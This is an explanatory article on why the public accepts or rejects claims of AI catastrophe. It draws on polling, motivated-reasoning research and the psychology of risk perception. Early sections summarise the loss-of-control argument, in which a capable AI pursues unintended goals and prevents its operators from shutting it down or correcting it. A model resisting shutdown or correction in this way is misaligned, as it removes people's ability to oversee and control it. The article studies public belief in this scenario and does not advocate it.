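# Fear, motivated reasoning and public belief in AI catastrophe

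## AI apocalypse narratives, emotion and motivated reasoning: the basic ideas

An AI apocalypse narrative is an account in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Such accounts began in fiction, but in recent decades philosophers, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies have offered versions as serious warnings, and pollsters have asked the public about them. The answers are hard to interpret because the technical argument is difficult and its conclusion is frightening. Psychologists have long studied how feelings affect people's estimates of risk and how wishes affect the way they weigh evidence. Both lines of research bear on why people accept or reject claims about AI catastrophe, and on how far anyone should rely on their judgement.

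### The central claim

AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at every kind of mental work. Current training methods give developers only indirect control over a system's goals, so a very capable system may pursue goals that nobody intended. People may then be unable to stop it, because being shut down or corrected would interfere with almost any goal, and a system that plans better than its operators could prevent both. In that case, humanity would lose control of its future, and might die out, as a side effect of the system pursuing its goals.

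*The Problem*, an online statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction, describes a system's behaviour as goal-oriented if the system persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. A chess program does this when it plays to win, whether or not it has desires or feelings.

Specialists usually speak of "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives nearly the same definition, and neither mentions death. Some experts think loss of control could lead to extinction. Others find such outcomes implausible because they expect that AI will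 never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Extinction also differs from a catastrophe that kills many people but leaves survivors. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, lists three routes by which AI might lead to global catastrophe. People could use it to fight more destructive wars. It could advance other sciences, such as biology, faster than governments can manage the dangers. Or developers could lose control of a system with superhuman planning ability, the route the review ties most directly to extinction. Someone can, without contradiction, expect an AI-assisted war to kill hundreds of millions of people and still dismiss the idea that AI will kill everyone. Permanent disempowerment differs from both outcomes because people survive but no longer decide what happens to them.

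Immediate harms are the damage that people already attribute to AI or expect from it soon, such as bias, fraud, misinformation and job loss. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) treated these harms as the subject of a narrative that rivals the one about extinction. Its supporters often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi surveyed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In a factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, extinction-type risks and immediate harms fell into separate groups. Respondents therefore do not seem to have a single opinion about "AI risk" that determines their views on both.

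### How the claim reached the public

AI apocalypse narratives have a long history in fiction. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein refuses to make a mate for his creature because he fears their descendants would endanger the human species. The citizens of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) ban machinery because of what it might become. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers kill most of humanity. *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films later brought the theme to far larger audiences. Scientific discussion has also drawn on this fiction. When the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control, he referred his audience to Butler's novel.

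Scholars who study AI tend to regard this inheritance as a nuisance. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 of them in the summer of 2020. The interviewees said public conversation was split between stories of threat and stories in which AI cures everything, and they blamed the news media, science fiction and technology companies competing for attention. These are specialists' impressions, and the study did not count the stories in circulation. Machines in films also often hate or resent people, whereas the modern argument for AI catastrophe requires only that they be indifferent to us.

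The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought that argument to a wide readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). The book sold more than 250,000 copies, appeared in 31 languages and was endorsed by Bill Gates and Elon Musk, according to *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to Britain's national assessment of research. The case study also reports an audience of over seven million people, but that figure probably counts plays rather than people, because it matches the combined views of Bostrom's TED talk on two websites (4.8 million and 2.2 million by October 2020). As evidence that the book changed minds, the university cited dozens of readers who had said so publicly. Readers who volunteer such remarks reveal little about everyone else, and the university was making a case for its own influence.

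On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but the leaders of Meta did not. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one percent and someone who put it at fifty could both sign it in good faith. Hinton's own estimates have varied widely. MIRI quotes him giving a 10 percent chance over 20 years on one occasion and more than 50 percent on another.

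Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, left no such latitude in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out their reasoning. Developers of a modern AI system start with billions of random numbers and let an automated process adjust them until the outputs are useful, which is closer to growing a plant than to building a machine. The resulting system may serve the training target only by accident. Evolution favoured humans who liked sugar because it carried energy, but humans went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to depart from its makers' intentions in some equally unforeseeable way, and then to treat people roughly as people treat orangutans, whose forests they clear without ill will. They compare humanity's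 position to playing against a strong chess engine, where nobody can predict the moves but the engine is certain to win.

Many critics think that last step is too confident. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not act aggressively and soon. Kraus (2025) put the objection in the title of a review of the book for the national security publication *Lawfare*, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Lay readers have to judge between positions this far apart, and the memorable parts of the case are the orangutan and sweetener examples and the book's title.

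### Feeling, attention and presentation

A title about an AI apocalypse produces a reaction before the reader has examined any argument. Psychologists use the word affect for the quick good or bad feeling that comes with thinking of something. It can be as slight as a moment of unease at the word "robot". Its valence is how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Fear and sadness are both unpleasant, so researchers also record arousal, which is how stirred up a person is. Fear is an unpleasant and usually agitated feeling about a threat. *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* (Ferrer, Klein and colleagues, 2018) describes the emotional side of risk perception by both valence and arousal, and notes that researchers typically measure it by asking about worry, anxiety or fear.

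Salience is how readily something comes to mind or holds attention. It often accompanies fear, but each can occur without the other. An advertising jingle is salient but not frightening, and someone who is terrified of house fires may go months without thinking of one.

Framing means presenting a matter so that some of its aspects stand out over others. For example, a newspaper could accurately report Hinton's estimate as a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years or a 90 percent chance that it does not. Researchers often use the term more loosely, to include messages that also differ in the information they give. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group of participants five headlines about existential threats from AI, another group five about immediate harms and a third five about benefits, while a control group saw none. Because each set of headlines contained different information,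 any later disagreement between the groups could be due to what they learned as much as to the difference in emphasis.

### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

Fear is a feeling about a threat, whereas a motive, in research on reasoning, is a wish about how the reasoning should come out. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguished between accuracy goals, where someone wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and directional goals, where someone wants a particular conclusion. Kunda counted reasoning toward either goal as motivated reasoning. The term now more often means reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach as well as by the evidence, and this narrower sense is the useful one here.

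In a 1987 experiment, Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy and light consumers did not differ in this way. This suggests that heavy consumers' better prior opinion of caffeine does not fully explain the women's result, because it should have made men who consumed a lot sceptical too.

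In Kunda's account, a person with a directional goal searches memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and adopts it only if the resulting case seems good enough to persuade a neutral observer. Because the person does not notice that this search is selective, they feel objective. A later caffeine experiment by Sherman and Kunda fits this account. Readers with a reason to reject a medical study rated its methods as weaker than other readers did, but they still recognised which parts were stronger.

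A sincere wish for accuracy does not guarantee good judgement either. People who expect to justify their views to others generally think more carefully and are less prone to several common biases, but Kunda also collected cases in which this failed. Incentives to be accurate did little to stop people from judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, irrelevant information swayed people more when they expected to justify their predictions. Careful thought helps only people who have a better method and recognise it as better. Experts disagree about how to judge the future of AI, so a conscientious member of the public may have no better method to use.

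The coffee drinkers also show that the people most threatened by an alarming message can be more resistant to it. A frightening claim about AI might therefore raise one person's estimate of the danger and lead another to look for flaws in the claim. Directional goals can also favour alarm, for instance in someone who has publicly predicted disaster and wants to be proved right.

### Possible, likely, worrying and urgent

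"Believing in" AI catastrophe can mean thinking it possible, thinking it likely, worrying about it, or wanting action on it. Thinking it possible commits a person to very little, since a one-in-a-million chance is still a possibility. Likelihood is a matter of degree and has to be stated for a given period. Worry is a feeling, while wanting action is a judgement about priorities that depends on the odds, how bad the outcome would be, and whether anything would help.

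A person can hold some of these attitudes without the others. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still rank preventing it above most other causes, because a one percent chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Many people would refuse to set policy by multiplying a guessed probability by a death toll, but the position is coherent. Another person may think disaster likely but want no action because they have concluded that nothing can be done.

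Ferrer and colleagues measured how closely such attitudes are related in practice, using illness instead of AI. They asked 94 people, recruited online, about 32 health problems that ranged from static shocks and nosebleeds to skin cancer and heart attacks. Participants rated how likely they were to get each one, how much they feared it, how serious it would be, and what priority they would give it if they could permanently rule out some of the conditions. Likelihood and fear had a correlation of only 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relation. Fear and priority correlated at 0.44, and physical seriousness and priority at 0.66. Likelihood and priority were almost uncorrelated, at −0.04.

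The choice of conditions explains part of that last result. Static shocks are common and harmless, and nobody would use a special power on them. If all 32 conditions had been equally serious, likelihood might have mattered more. The attitudes are also easier to tell apart for some dangers than for others. *Assessment tools for disease risk perception in chronic patients*, a 2026 review, reports that a longer questionnaire by Ferrer's group distinguished judged likelihood, fear and a gut sense of vulnerability well for heart disease, but less well for cancer and diabetes. A person's own illness is also a different kind of danger from the end of humanity. Still, the 32-condition study is good evidence that researchers cannot measure one of these attitudes and infer the others from it.

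Survey questions can also blur the difference between possibility and likelihood. In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely they thought it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes, which combines the two. They later suspected that the question also mixed in the size of the impact, and in subsequent experiments they added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact. The press release from the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. A respondent could agree with that because they judged catastrophe probable, because they thought it was conceivable, or because they found the thought unpleasant and made no estimate at all.

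### From the message to the survey answer

Suppose someone sees a headline in which a well-known scientist warns of human extinction. They feel fear, or perhaps only slight distaste, and further coverage or a remembered film may keep the subject on their mind for weeks. When they consider whether the warning is true, their wishes affect their judgment, as do their opinion of the scientist and the views of people they usually agree with. Months later a pollster calls with a question worded in terms of "risk", "concern" or "the next ten years", and the person fits what they now think into one of the available answers. Researchers can compare that answer with expert forecasts, and philosophers can ask whether a belief that started as fear is any less justified for it, but both must first establish which of the four attitudes the answer recorded.

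## What polls show, and how wording changes the answer

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans whose answers a newspaper could report as belief in AI catastrophe ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters. The low figure comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), in which the online magazine The Argument reports its own early-summer poll. The high figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a figure in between, from a poll that the London firm Public First ran for the news outlet Politico.

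Three other polls are useful for comparison. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked an unusually large sample a question about AI and extinction. Eleven days later, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) ran its own poll, partly to check YouGov's findings with different questions. In early 2026, YouGov asked about technology in general.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
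|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023; 20,810 US adults | How concerned are you "about the possibility" that AI will wipe out humanity? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities | 14 April 2023; 2,444 US adults | How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 10 years, and within 50? | At least moderately likely: 9% (10 years), 22% (50 years) |
| YouGov | 18 February to 1 March 2026; 2,177 adult US citizens | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
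| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered US voters | How likely is humanity to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico, reported by Anadolu Agency | 13 to 15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

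CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and want to slow development but not stop it. Harm to people covers anything from one injury to extinction, so someone can share that worry without accepting any AI apocalypse narrative.

Some of the spread in the table is due to timing. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, recounted that in the days before Politico's poll, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive called on American AI companies to slow down together. YouGov's poll for *The Economist* later that week was headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

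But opinion moved much less when the question stayed the same. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent the month before. That question is about society today, not extinction, so it is only a rough guide. Still, the apparent rise from 27 percent in June to 63 or 73 percent in September is far larger, and wording probably accounts for much of it.

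### "Concerned", "likely" and "a risk"

When a poll asks how concerned people are "about the possibility" of extinction, two people who agree on the odds may still answer differently, one saying "very" because extinction would be terrible and the other "not very" because it is unlikely. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is even easier to agree with, because a threat may fail and a potential threat may never arise. YouGov asked more bluntly about AI ending humanity. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned in YouGov's September 2026 poll. Even the liberal figure is well below Quinnipiac's 73 percent for all adults. The two pollsters may have reached somewhat different people, but their samples would have to differ a lot to produce that gap.

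Concern in this sense also differs from the worry people feel in ordinary life. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about negative effects of any kind from AI, an estimated 72 percent worried little or not at all, and 28 percent worried at least a fair amount. In the same month, 46 percent told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Many of that 46 percent were probably agreeing that extinction would be a serious matter, since a literal reading would mean that more people were concerned about extinction than were worried about AI.

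Respondents also use "likely" loosely. In 2023 YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. Seventy percent of Americans called nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62 percent said so of an act of God, and 44 percent of AI. A quarter said so of an alien invasion. Some of them may believe it, but "somewhat likely" probably often means "I can imagine it happening". People are more selective when a question sets a deadline, and Rethink Priorities' figure more than doubled when the period grew from ten years to fifty.

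Politico asked about the size of a risk, and the result depends on which answers the reader counts. The widely reported figure of "about two-thirds" is the 63 percent who chose "moderate" or higher. Without the "moderate" group, it falls to 37 percent, ten points above The Argument's figure for "likely". "Moderate" might mean a 30 percent chance to one respondent and a 1 percent chance of something dreadful to another. Landymore reported that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. None of these answers measures fear, though the headline of Landymore's article describes most Americans as "terrified".

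Polls sometimes find less concern about a broad threat than about one example of it. In 2023 YouGov found 46 percent concerned that AI could end the human race, but in 2026 it found only 41 percent concerned that technology could. The second figure should be at least as high, because technology includes AI as well as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and there is no sign that worry about AI fell between the two polls. A named cause probably gives people something definite to picture, whereas "a technology" may make them think of their phones. In the same 2026 survey, 84 percent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, about twice as many as were concerned about extinction.

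Conditions in a question also affect the answers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans think such AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". A respondent who expects good safeguards can agree with that and still feel safe. "Significant harm" is also much milder than extinction.

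Other questions have people choose from a list of threats, which shows how people rank the threats but not how likely they think each one is. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still pick nuclear war as its most likely cause. When Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, only about 4 percent chose AI, fewer than chose any of the four other specific threats listed. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens pick up to three causes in August 2025, and 55 percent picked nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic.

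Some of the 73 percent who expect AI to threaten human survival were probably thinking of wars or terrorists rather than loss of control. Quinnipiac also asked which prospect was more concerning, and 52 percent said people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent said autonomous AI agents.

Wording changes how many people express negative views of AI in general, but apparently not whether they outnumber those with positive views. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. The Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, which 37 percent chose, while 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Offering "not sure" as an answer has a similar effect. Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that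 up to about a fifth of people choose it on some AI questions. Pollsters who leave it out push those people into giving an opinion, and there may be many of them on a subject as remote as extinction.

Data from other countries mostly concern this general mood. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polls by the research group GovAI, found that the British and American publics may both lean towards concern, but that results vary between surveys and many people report mixed feelings. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in a Gallup survey of many countries, people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. YouGov found a similar pattern within the United States in 2023. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63 percent were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity,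 compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Neither result shows that using AI causes worry, since frequent users also differ from other people in age, work and the news they read. But both are evidence against the idea that mainly people who have never tried AI fear it.

### One in twenty, or one in fifteen million

Some surveys ask for numerical probabilities, which may avoid the problem of vague words. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated the chances of various catastrophes. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, close to the tournament experts' figure. For extinction caused by AI, their median estimate was 2 percent.

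The institute then sent the same sample a follow-up survey in a different format. Participants first saw ten reference events with their odds, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the missing number in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction by 2100. The median answer was now 1 in 15 million, and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

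The same group of people gave an estimate of 5 percent, or 1 in 20, in the original format and 1 in 15,000,000 in the new one, which is 750,000 times smaller. For AI, their estimate went from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30,000,000, which is 600,000 times smaller. None of the reference events on the list was evidence about extinction.

The most likely explanation is anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates near a number they have just seen or have in mind. A request for a percentage brings to mind a scale from 0 to 100, where 5 is already close to the bottom. A list of odds that runs from a coin toss to a newborn becoming president includes much smaller probabilities.

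Rounding makes this worse. Most people give percentages in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1. A person who believes the chance of extinction is one in a million would have to write 0.0001 percent. If they write 1 percent instead, they overstate their own belief by a factor of 10,000, and if they write 0, they call extinction impossible. When a survey asks for percentages, many people who think extinction is very unlikely but possible will therefore answer 1 percent or more.

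Few people have practice with such numbers either. They hear percentages in weather forecasts and election coverage, mostly between 5 and 95, and they hear long odds in connection with lotteries. In daily life, it is usually sensible to ignore a danger whether its chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. A participant may therefore start with a phrase such as "extremely unlikely" and look for a number that seems to match it. That might be 1 or 5 when the answer is a percentage, but when the lightning strike is given for comparison, the number has to be in the millions.

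The answers given as odds may not reflect what people really think, because the examples beside the question could have shaped them. The medians were just below the odds of a newborn becoming president, which is what someone would answer if they reasoned only that extinction must be less likely than that. If the list had consisted of car accidents and shared birthdays, the answers might have been thousands of times higher. The follow-up changed both the probability format and the examples, so the result does not show which mattered more. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one group the same events as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003 percent, and another group odds with only everyday examples.

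The smaller estimate is also hard to believe, taken literally. If the risk stayed constant, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 would mean one extinction in about 1.2 billion years. Mammal species typically last about a million years, and only humans have nuclear weapons. Few of the graduates would probably have defended their figure if someone had shown them what it implied.

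The ratio between the two risks changed much less between formats than the estimates themselves. The median for AI was 40 percent of the median for all causes in the percentage format and 50 percent in the odds format. Surveys like this may be a reasonable way to learn which dangers people consider greater, even when they are useless for measuring how great people think each danger is.

This makes it hard to argue that fear has inflated the public's estimate of AI risk. These graduates look about as alarmed as many specialists if we go by their answer of 2 percent, but complacent if we go by 1 in 30 million, which a critic could as easily blame on wishful thinking. Their estimates changed too much with the question for us to identify an error and explain it.

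### Belief and priority

In The Argument's poll, believing that AI would probably wipe out humanity seems to have made voters hardly any more inclined to name it as a leading issue. About 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, and 25 percent of all voters thought so but left AI off their list of two top issues. That leaves about 2 percent who both thought extinction likely and listed AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought it likely. Only 6 percent of all voters listed AI, so among everyone else about 4 voters in 73 did, or one in eighteen. Both fractions are rough because the published figures are rounded.

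The magazine's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A voter limited to two issues may choose prices and health care and still care a good deal about AI. Some may see no way to vote on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on an Associated Press-NORC poll in which few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI.

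In that poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm as highly important. Respondents could call every goal important without choosing among them, so the eight-in-ten figure overstates priority as badly as The Argument's 6 percent understates it.

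*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants estimated how likely extinction was and how likely it would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority. The median American put the chance at 5 percent this century and the threshold at around 30 percent. Participants wanted society to devote much greater resources to preventing extinction, but they saw it as one important issue among several. An earlier study by Caviola and two other colleagues, which one of them described in the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), also found that most people judge extinction very bad and want governments to spend money on preventing it.

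A threshold of 30 percent will seem absurdly high to anyone who multiplies the odds by the death toll, since even a 5 percent chance of extinction then outweighs almost any other cause. But a top priority also has to be something that money and effort can change, and many people doubt that they can do much about extinction. A person might also distrust any figure for such an event and want a wide margin before acting on it. That distrust seems sensible given the Forecasting Research Institute's result.

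Coleman and colleagues gave participants reasons to rank extinction prevention higher, but the participants' views hardly changed. This makes it less likely that people had simply failed to do the calculation, but it doesn't show that they had weighed the matter well, since people can be just as stubborn about a gut reaction. The median threshold was plausibly well above the median estimate, but the exact sixfold ratio is unreliable because both figures are percentages and people use the low end of that scale loosely.

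Respondents who say extinction is likely, even though little follows from that answer, may mean different things by it. Some have surely never considered the question before and make up an answer. Others may say "likely" to express dislike of the industry; in Quinnipiac University Poll's survey, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A third group may sincerely expect catastrophe but think nothing can prevent it, or avoid the subject because it upsets them. The Argument's two questions do not distinguish between these groups, and only the third holds the belief that the headline attributes to all of them.

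Respondents do support action when a pollster proposes it. Eighty-six percent of Quinnipiac's sample would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In Politico's poll, 48 percent wanted to pause development and 31 percent to continue it, so at least 15 percent of the sample saw a moderate or greater risk of human destruction but did not choose a pause. Agreeing to a rule that binds someone else is easy, and it reveals less about a belief than choosing AI for a short list of priorities would.

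Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will remain theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Jain compares this to *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls showed that overturning it would be unpopular, but gave little warning of how badly it would hurt Republicans. If AI follows the same course, people who already call extinction likely should be among the first to rank AI higher among their concerns after a serious accident. If they do so no sooner than other voters, their earlier answers probably meant very little.

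## Dread and the affect heuristic

Dislike of the AI industry can make disaster seem more probable to people, as well as influencing what they tell pollsters. Hardly anyone can work out the chance that AI will kill everyone, but most people know at once whether they like the thought of AI. The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky or beneficial something is by how they feel about it. People who do this sincerely report how large the risk seems to them, without noticing that the impression came from a feeling.

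*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) compares memory to a store of images that experience has tagged as good or bad. A person who needs a quick judgement consults the tags, which takes less effort than listing pros and cons. This often works well. The neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose ideas the paper draws on, argued that people make worse decisions when brain damage has removed such tags. But a tag's reliability depends on the experience behind it, and nobody has experienced human extinction. Any feeling about it has to come from something else, such as a film, a news story or a frustrating conversation with a chatbot.

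### What makes a technology seem risky

In the 1970s many people thought nuclear power far more dangerous than specialists did. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues in Oregon tried to find out why by asking people to rate their impressions numerically, a method that became known as the psychometric paradigm. Their 1978 survey covered 30 activities and technologies and had 76 participants, all members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. *Rating the Risks*, an article from the same line of research, compares League members with students, Active Club members and experts.

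Participants ranked the 30 items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. League members and students ranked nuclear power first. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it much lower. The researchers could find technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' scores followed those estimates so closely that they seem to have taken "risk" to mean annual deaths. Laypeople's scores followed the estimates only moderately.

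Part of the difference came from how many deaths people expected in a disastrous year. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. Prompt deaths exclude those from later cancers, so this estimate is not quite comparable with the respondents' figures. But few of the other 29 items had much potential for disaster, so the researchers looked for further explanations.

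Participants rated each item on nine scales: how voluntary the risk is, how soon it kills, how well the people exposed understand it, how well science understands it, how much control those exposed have over it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or feel great dread, and how likely an accident is to be fatal. Nuclear power scored at or near the undesirable end of every scale. Participants rated X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, as more familiar, more voluntary and much less dreadful.

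Many of the scales overlapped. For example, people tended to see voluntary risks as familiar and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis to combine the overlapping scales. They averaged the ratings of each of the 30 hazards on each of the nine scales, then calculated how strongly each pair of scales was correlated. When several scales are strongly correlated, one weighted sum can replace them with little loss of information. Factor analysis finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation among the hazards, then a second, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation. A final step, called rotation, adjusts the weights so that each scale is associated mainly with one sum. Two sums were enough to represent all nine scales.

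Slovic's 1987 review of this work mapped 81 hazards on the two dimensions, which by then had their standard names. "Dread risk" combined ratings of a hazard as catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and frightening. "Unknown risk" combined ratings of it as new, unobservable, poorly understood and slow to take effect. Dread risk better predicted how risky a hazard seemed to lay people. In the earlier *Rating the Risks*, the League's and the students' risk scores could be predicted almost perfectly from dread, the likelihood that an accident would be fatal, and the deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The experts' scores were not related to any of the nine scales.

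More recent data support the importance of dread but not a clear division of risk perception into two dimensions. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, introduced the Basel Risk Norms, a set of ratings for 1,004 possible sources of risk. About 1,500 people rated how risky or safe the items were, and another 2,360 rated them on the nine scales. Two dimensions again accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation, but most of that came from the first, and the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first dimension resembled dread and had a correlation of 0.82 with judged risk. Newness and unfamiliarity, which the earlier division would place in a separate dimension, were at least as closely related to the first dimension as to the second. The "unknown risk" dimension in earlier studies may therefore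 partly reflect the particular hazards they listed.

Artificial intelligence is among the 1,004 items, but its ratings cannot show where it falls today, because Hussain and colleagues finished collecting them in October 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The raters also saw only the phrase "artificial intelligence", so some may have pictured a killer robot and others a chess program. An AI apocalypse narrative would presumably rate near the extreme on almost every scale, since it describes a new, involuntary and uncontrollable danger that kills everyone. This is inferred from the story's content, and a person can know that a story fits that description without feeling anything about it.

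### Dread without emotion

The last point is also an objection to the usual reading of the psychometric studies. Researchers have to name the dimensions that factor analysis produces, and "dread" suggests an emotion, but most of the scales behind it are about deaths and control. Even the scale that mentions dread, at least in the wording the Basel raters saw, is about whether "individuals" have great dread of a risk, and a rater can answer that about other people while feeling calm.

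In a doctoral thesis, *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) tested whether emotion affects these ratings. In a three-stage study of 1,838 people from 28 countries, some participants received questions in neutral language and others received emotional versions. The emotional wording mostly affected ratings of personal control and voluntary choice. It did not change ratings of how severe the consequences would be, which had much more influence on the overall judgement. Griffiths concluded that the dread dimension is mainly an unemotional measure of how bad the outcome would be.

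Questionnaire wording is a weak way to frighten people, so real fear might still have changed the severity ratings. There is also evidence that feelings matter beyond what the nine scales measure. Hussain and colleagues used the scales to predict how risky each item would seem, and found that the variation the scales left unexplained was still associated with words that other people had rated as unpleasant, frightening or otherwise emotional. Emotion may well affect judged risk, then, but a high dread score is poor evidence that it has.

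Someone who rates extinction from AI as catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable is simply describing extinction accurately. If that person also calls AI very risky, they may be judging the size of the possible loss, as the League members seem to have done with nuclear power. To show that fear raised their estimate, a researcher would have to change how afraid they feel without changing the facts they are given.

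### Liking, risk and benefit

Finucane and colleagues started from an odd pattern in earlier surveys. Among real activities, risk and benefit should tend to rise together, because people ban or abandon activities that are dangerous and useless. Participants in a 1978 survey saw little systematic relation between the two, but in several other surveys, people thought that the more beneficial a technology was, the less risky it was. They rated antibiotics and vaccines high in benefit and low in risk, and cigarettes and alcohol low in benefit and high in risk.

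In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit depended on whether people liked the technology. Feelings could explain the link if people who feel good about X-rays conclude that they are both useful and safe. But it could also arise without feelings, if people asked about risk subtract the benefits in their heads and report the net result.

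If people use feelings as a shortcut, they should do it more when they are in a hurry. Finucane and colleagues tested this with 54 psychology students in Western Australia, who rated the risk and benefit of 23 items on seven-point scales. One group had no time limit. The other had 5.2 seconds per item, timed by a clock on the screen, and if they took longer the computer beeped until they answered.

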